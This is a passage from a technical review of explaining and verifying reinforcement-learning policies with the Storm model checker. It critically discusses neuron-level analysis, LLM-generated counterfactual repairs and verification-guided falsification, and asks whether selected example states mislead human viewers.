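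For a taxi policy, Gross and Spieker compared the 12 states associated with finishing one job with probability 1 to the 206 associated with finishing two with probability 1. For two jobs, the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked highest among the inputs. To check this, they cut the connections from those inputs and ran Storm again. The probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were choosing among the four destinations at random.

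They also divided the 206 states into 22 critical and 184 non-critical ones, using the gap in the policy's learned values. Whether the passenger was on board ranked among the top inputs only for the critical states. The groups of closely linked neurons for the two kinds of state overlapped by about 93 per cent, so mostly the same parts of the network handled both.

Storm's probabilities before and after the cut are exact for the model, but the correlations are measured across so few states that they are unreliable signs of a real connection. Among unrelated, normally distributed activities, about one pair in 20 would have a correlation stronger than 0.58 across 12 states, or 0.42 across 22. Gross and Spieker also suggest that most of the decision-making happens in the second hidden layer, because its neurons ranked highest on average. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The cutting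 experiment is an easy test, since a policy cannot do the taxi's job without knowing the destination.

### Asking a language model what went wrong

In the earlier paper *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gross and Spieker explain decisions in words rather than through neurons. Their example is a cleaning robot that must not run out of energy, charge at the wrong time, leave a dirty room or idle when it should work. From the verified Markov chain, they extract each decision that leads directly to a violation. They give GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, a description of the task, the state and the action, and ask what went wrong. The model returns an explanation and an alternative action. They then replace the original action in the policy with the alternative and run Storm again.

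They gave the language model either a description in ordinary English or the formal model in code. For comparison, they also took the policy's second choice. The table gives the probability of each violation.

| Violation | Original policy | English description | Formal model | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Wrong charging | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
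| Wrong room change | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong idling | 0.023 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |

With the English description, the language model's advice worked better than the second choice on the energy problem and equally well on the others. A more specific description of the energy problem lowered the probability of running out of energy to 0.265, so the result depends heavily on the wording. The second check is essential because two of the repairs in the table made the policy worse.

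These probabilities are exact for the model, but they validate only the new actions, not the reasons given for them. Gross and Spieker read 44 of the explanations about energy and judged roughly three-quarters to be correct, with the rest giving a wrong reason or poor advice. They acknowledge that these judgments may be subjective.

The method examines only the last decision before a violation. The car with the 10.5 m threshold makes its mistake 17 decisions earlier, so a language model asked about the last decision might invent a fault in a correct action. ReachECO's backward search would give the model a better state to explain.

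### A readable model and the failures it misses

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, try to make the model itself readable. Their framework works as follows:

1. Group the states from recorded runs and draw a graph of the moves between groups, using a summarising method called CAPS. Each group has a description made of yes-or-no statements and a risk estimate from a network that predicts future safety costs.
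2. Label high-risk groups as unsafe. Ask Storm whether the policy reaches its goal without entering one, with at least the required probability. If it does not, Storm returns a path through the graph as a counterexample.
3. If Storm finds no violation, run the policy from the riskiest recorded states. Where five learned encoders agree about a state, the recorded data probably cover it, so alter the state to make it less familiar.
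4. Report a violation whenever the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

Le and colleagues tested the framework on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulation of insulin dosing. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each. They ran the search anyway, with a budget of 100 episodes, and it reported 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. On insulin dosing, an existing fuzzer called DRLFuzz reported the most violations, 100, but they were closer to the recorded data.

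The readable graph represents the policy only roughly. Its action matched the policy's in about 83 per cent of the groups in Navigation2, 51 per cent in Maze and 37 per cent for insulin dosing. When the states were grouped with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, these figures were even lower, and Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none elsewhere.

A further test added a shield that switches to a safer policy when the predicted risk is high. Storm then found no violations in the graph for either navigation task, but the search still reported 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2, so checking the graph alone would have missed them.

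Le and colleagues claim that the whole procedure misses a violation with probability at most $\delta$. Their proof assumes that the graph covers every unsafe run or flags the state where the run begins, that the risk estimate is accurate to within a fixed error everywhere, and that the encoders recognise unfamiliar states with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first assumption is close to what the procedure is supposed to establish, because a graph built from recorded runs can omit moves that don't appear in them. The proof also assumes that the search will reach the unsafe run, although the search budget is limited.

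Storm therefore proves properties of the graph, not of the policy. Even a counterexample may be a false alarm, as in predicate abstraction. The violation counts come from a learned risk estimate, not from observed collisions. The same estimate is used to label the groups, trigger the shield and report the violations, so a danger it underestimates may be missed in all three. Altered states far from the recorded data could be new failures or situations that can't occur. Le and colleagues did not test whether people understand the graph.

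### Striking examples or a map of the failures

The main objection to all these explanations is that a few striking states can make viewers think they understand a policy when it fails in states they haven't seen. Suppose a viewer sees the car with the 10.5 m threshold travelling at 10 m/s, at distances of 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4 m from the obstacle. All four states are critical, and the car brakes correctly in each. The viewer has good reason to approve the policy, but the car crashes from half of its starting distances beyond 10.5 m. Real viewers made the same kind of error in the experiment by Frost and colleagues.

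Defenders of the approach can reply that verification lets others check how the states were selected. Importance-driven testing sorts the states of a finite model into safe and failing ones, and preimage methods enclose the regions where a network takes a given action. An explanation can then include examples from every region, along with the size of each region and what remains undecided. In the drone model at a noise level of 0.75, the policy had avoidable failures in 15 of 25,517 states. A random sample of ten states would include one of these about once in 170 attempts, while the model checker lists all 15.

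This answers the part of the objection about selection if the regions come from a sound analysis. The shielded policies of Le and colleagues show what can happen without one. Even with a sound analysis, a person may still draw the wrong conclusion from the examples. A map may also be too complicated to read, as with the 1,002 pieces PREMAP produced for one aircraft task, so someone has to choose which pieces to show.

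There is almost no evidence for the part of the reply that concerns people. None of the three papers that combine explanation with model checking tested its explanations on users. The closest result is the rise from 15 to 36 per cent when people saw runs from the relevant room, but those runs came from an exploration policy, not a verified map. A direct test would show one group critical states and another group examples from verified regions, then ask both where the policy fails. The correct answers would come from the verified map, whereas Huang and colleagues had to approximate them with a few hand-picked situations.
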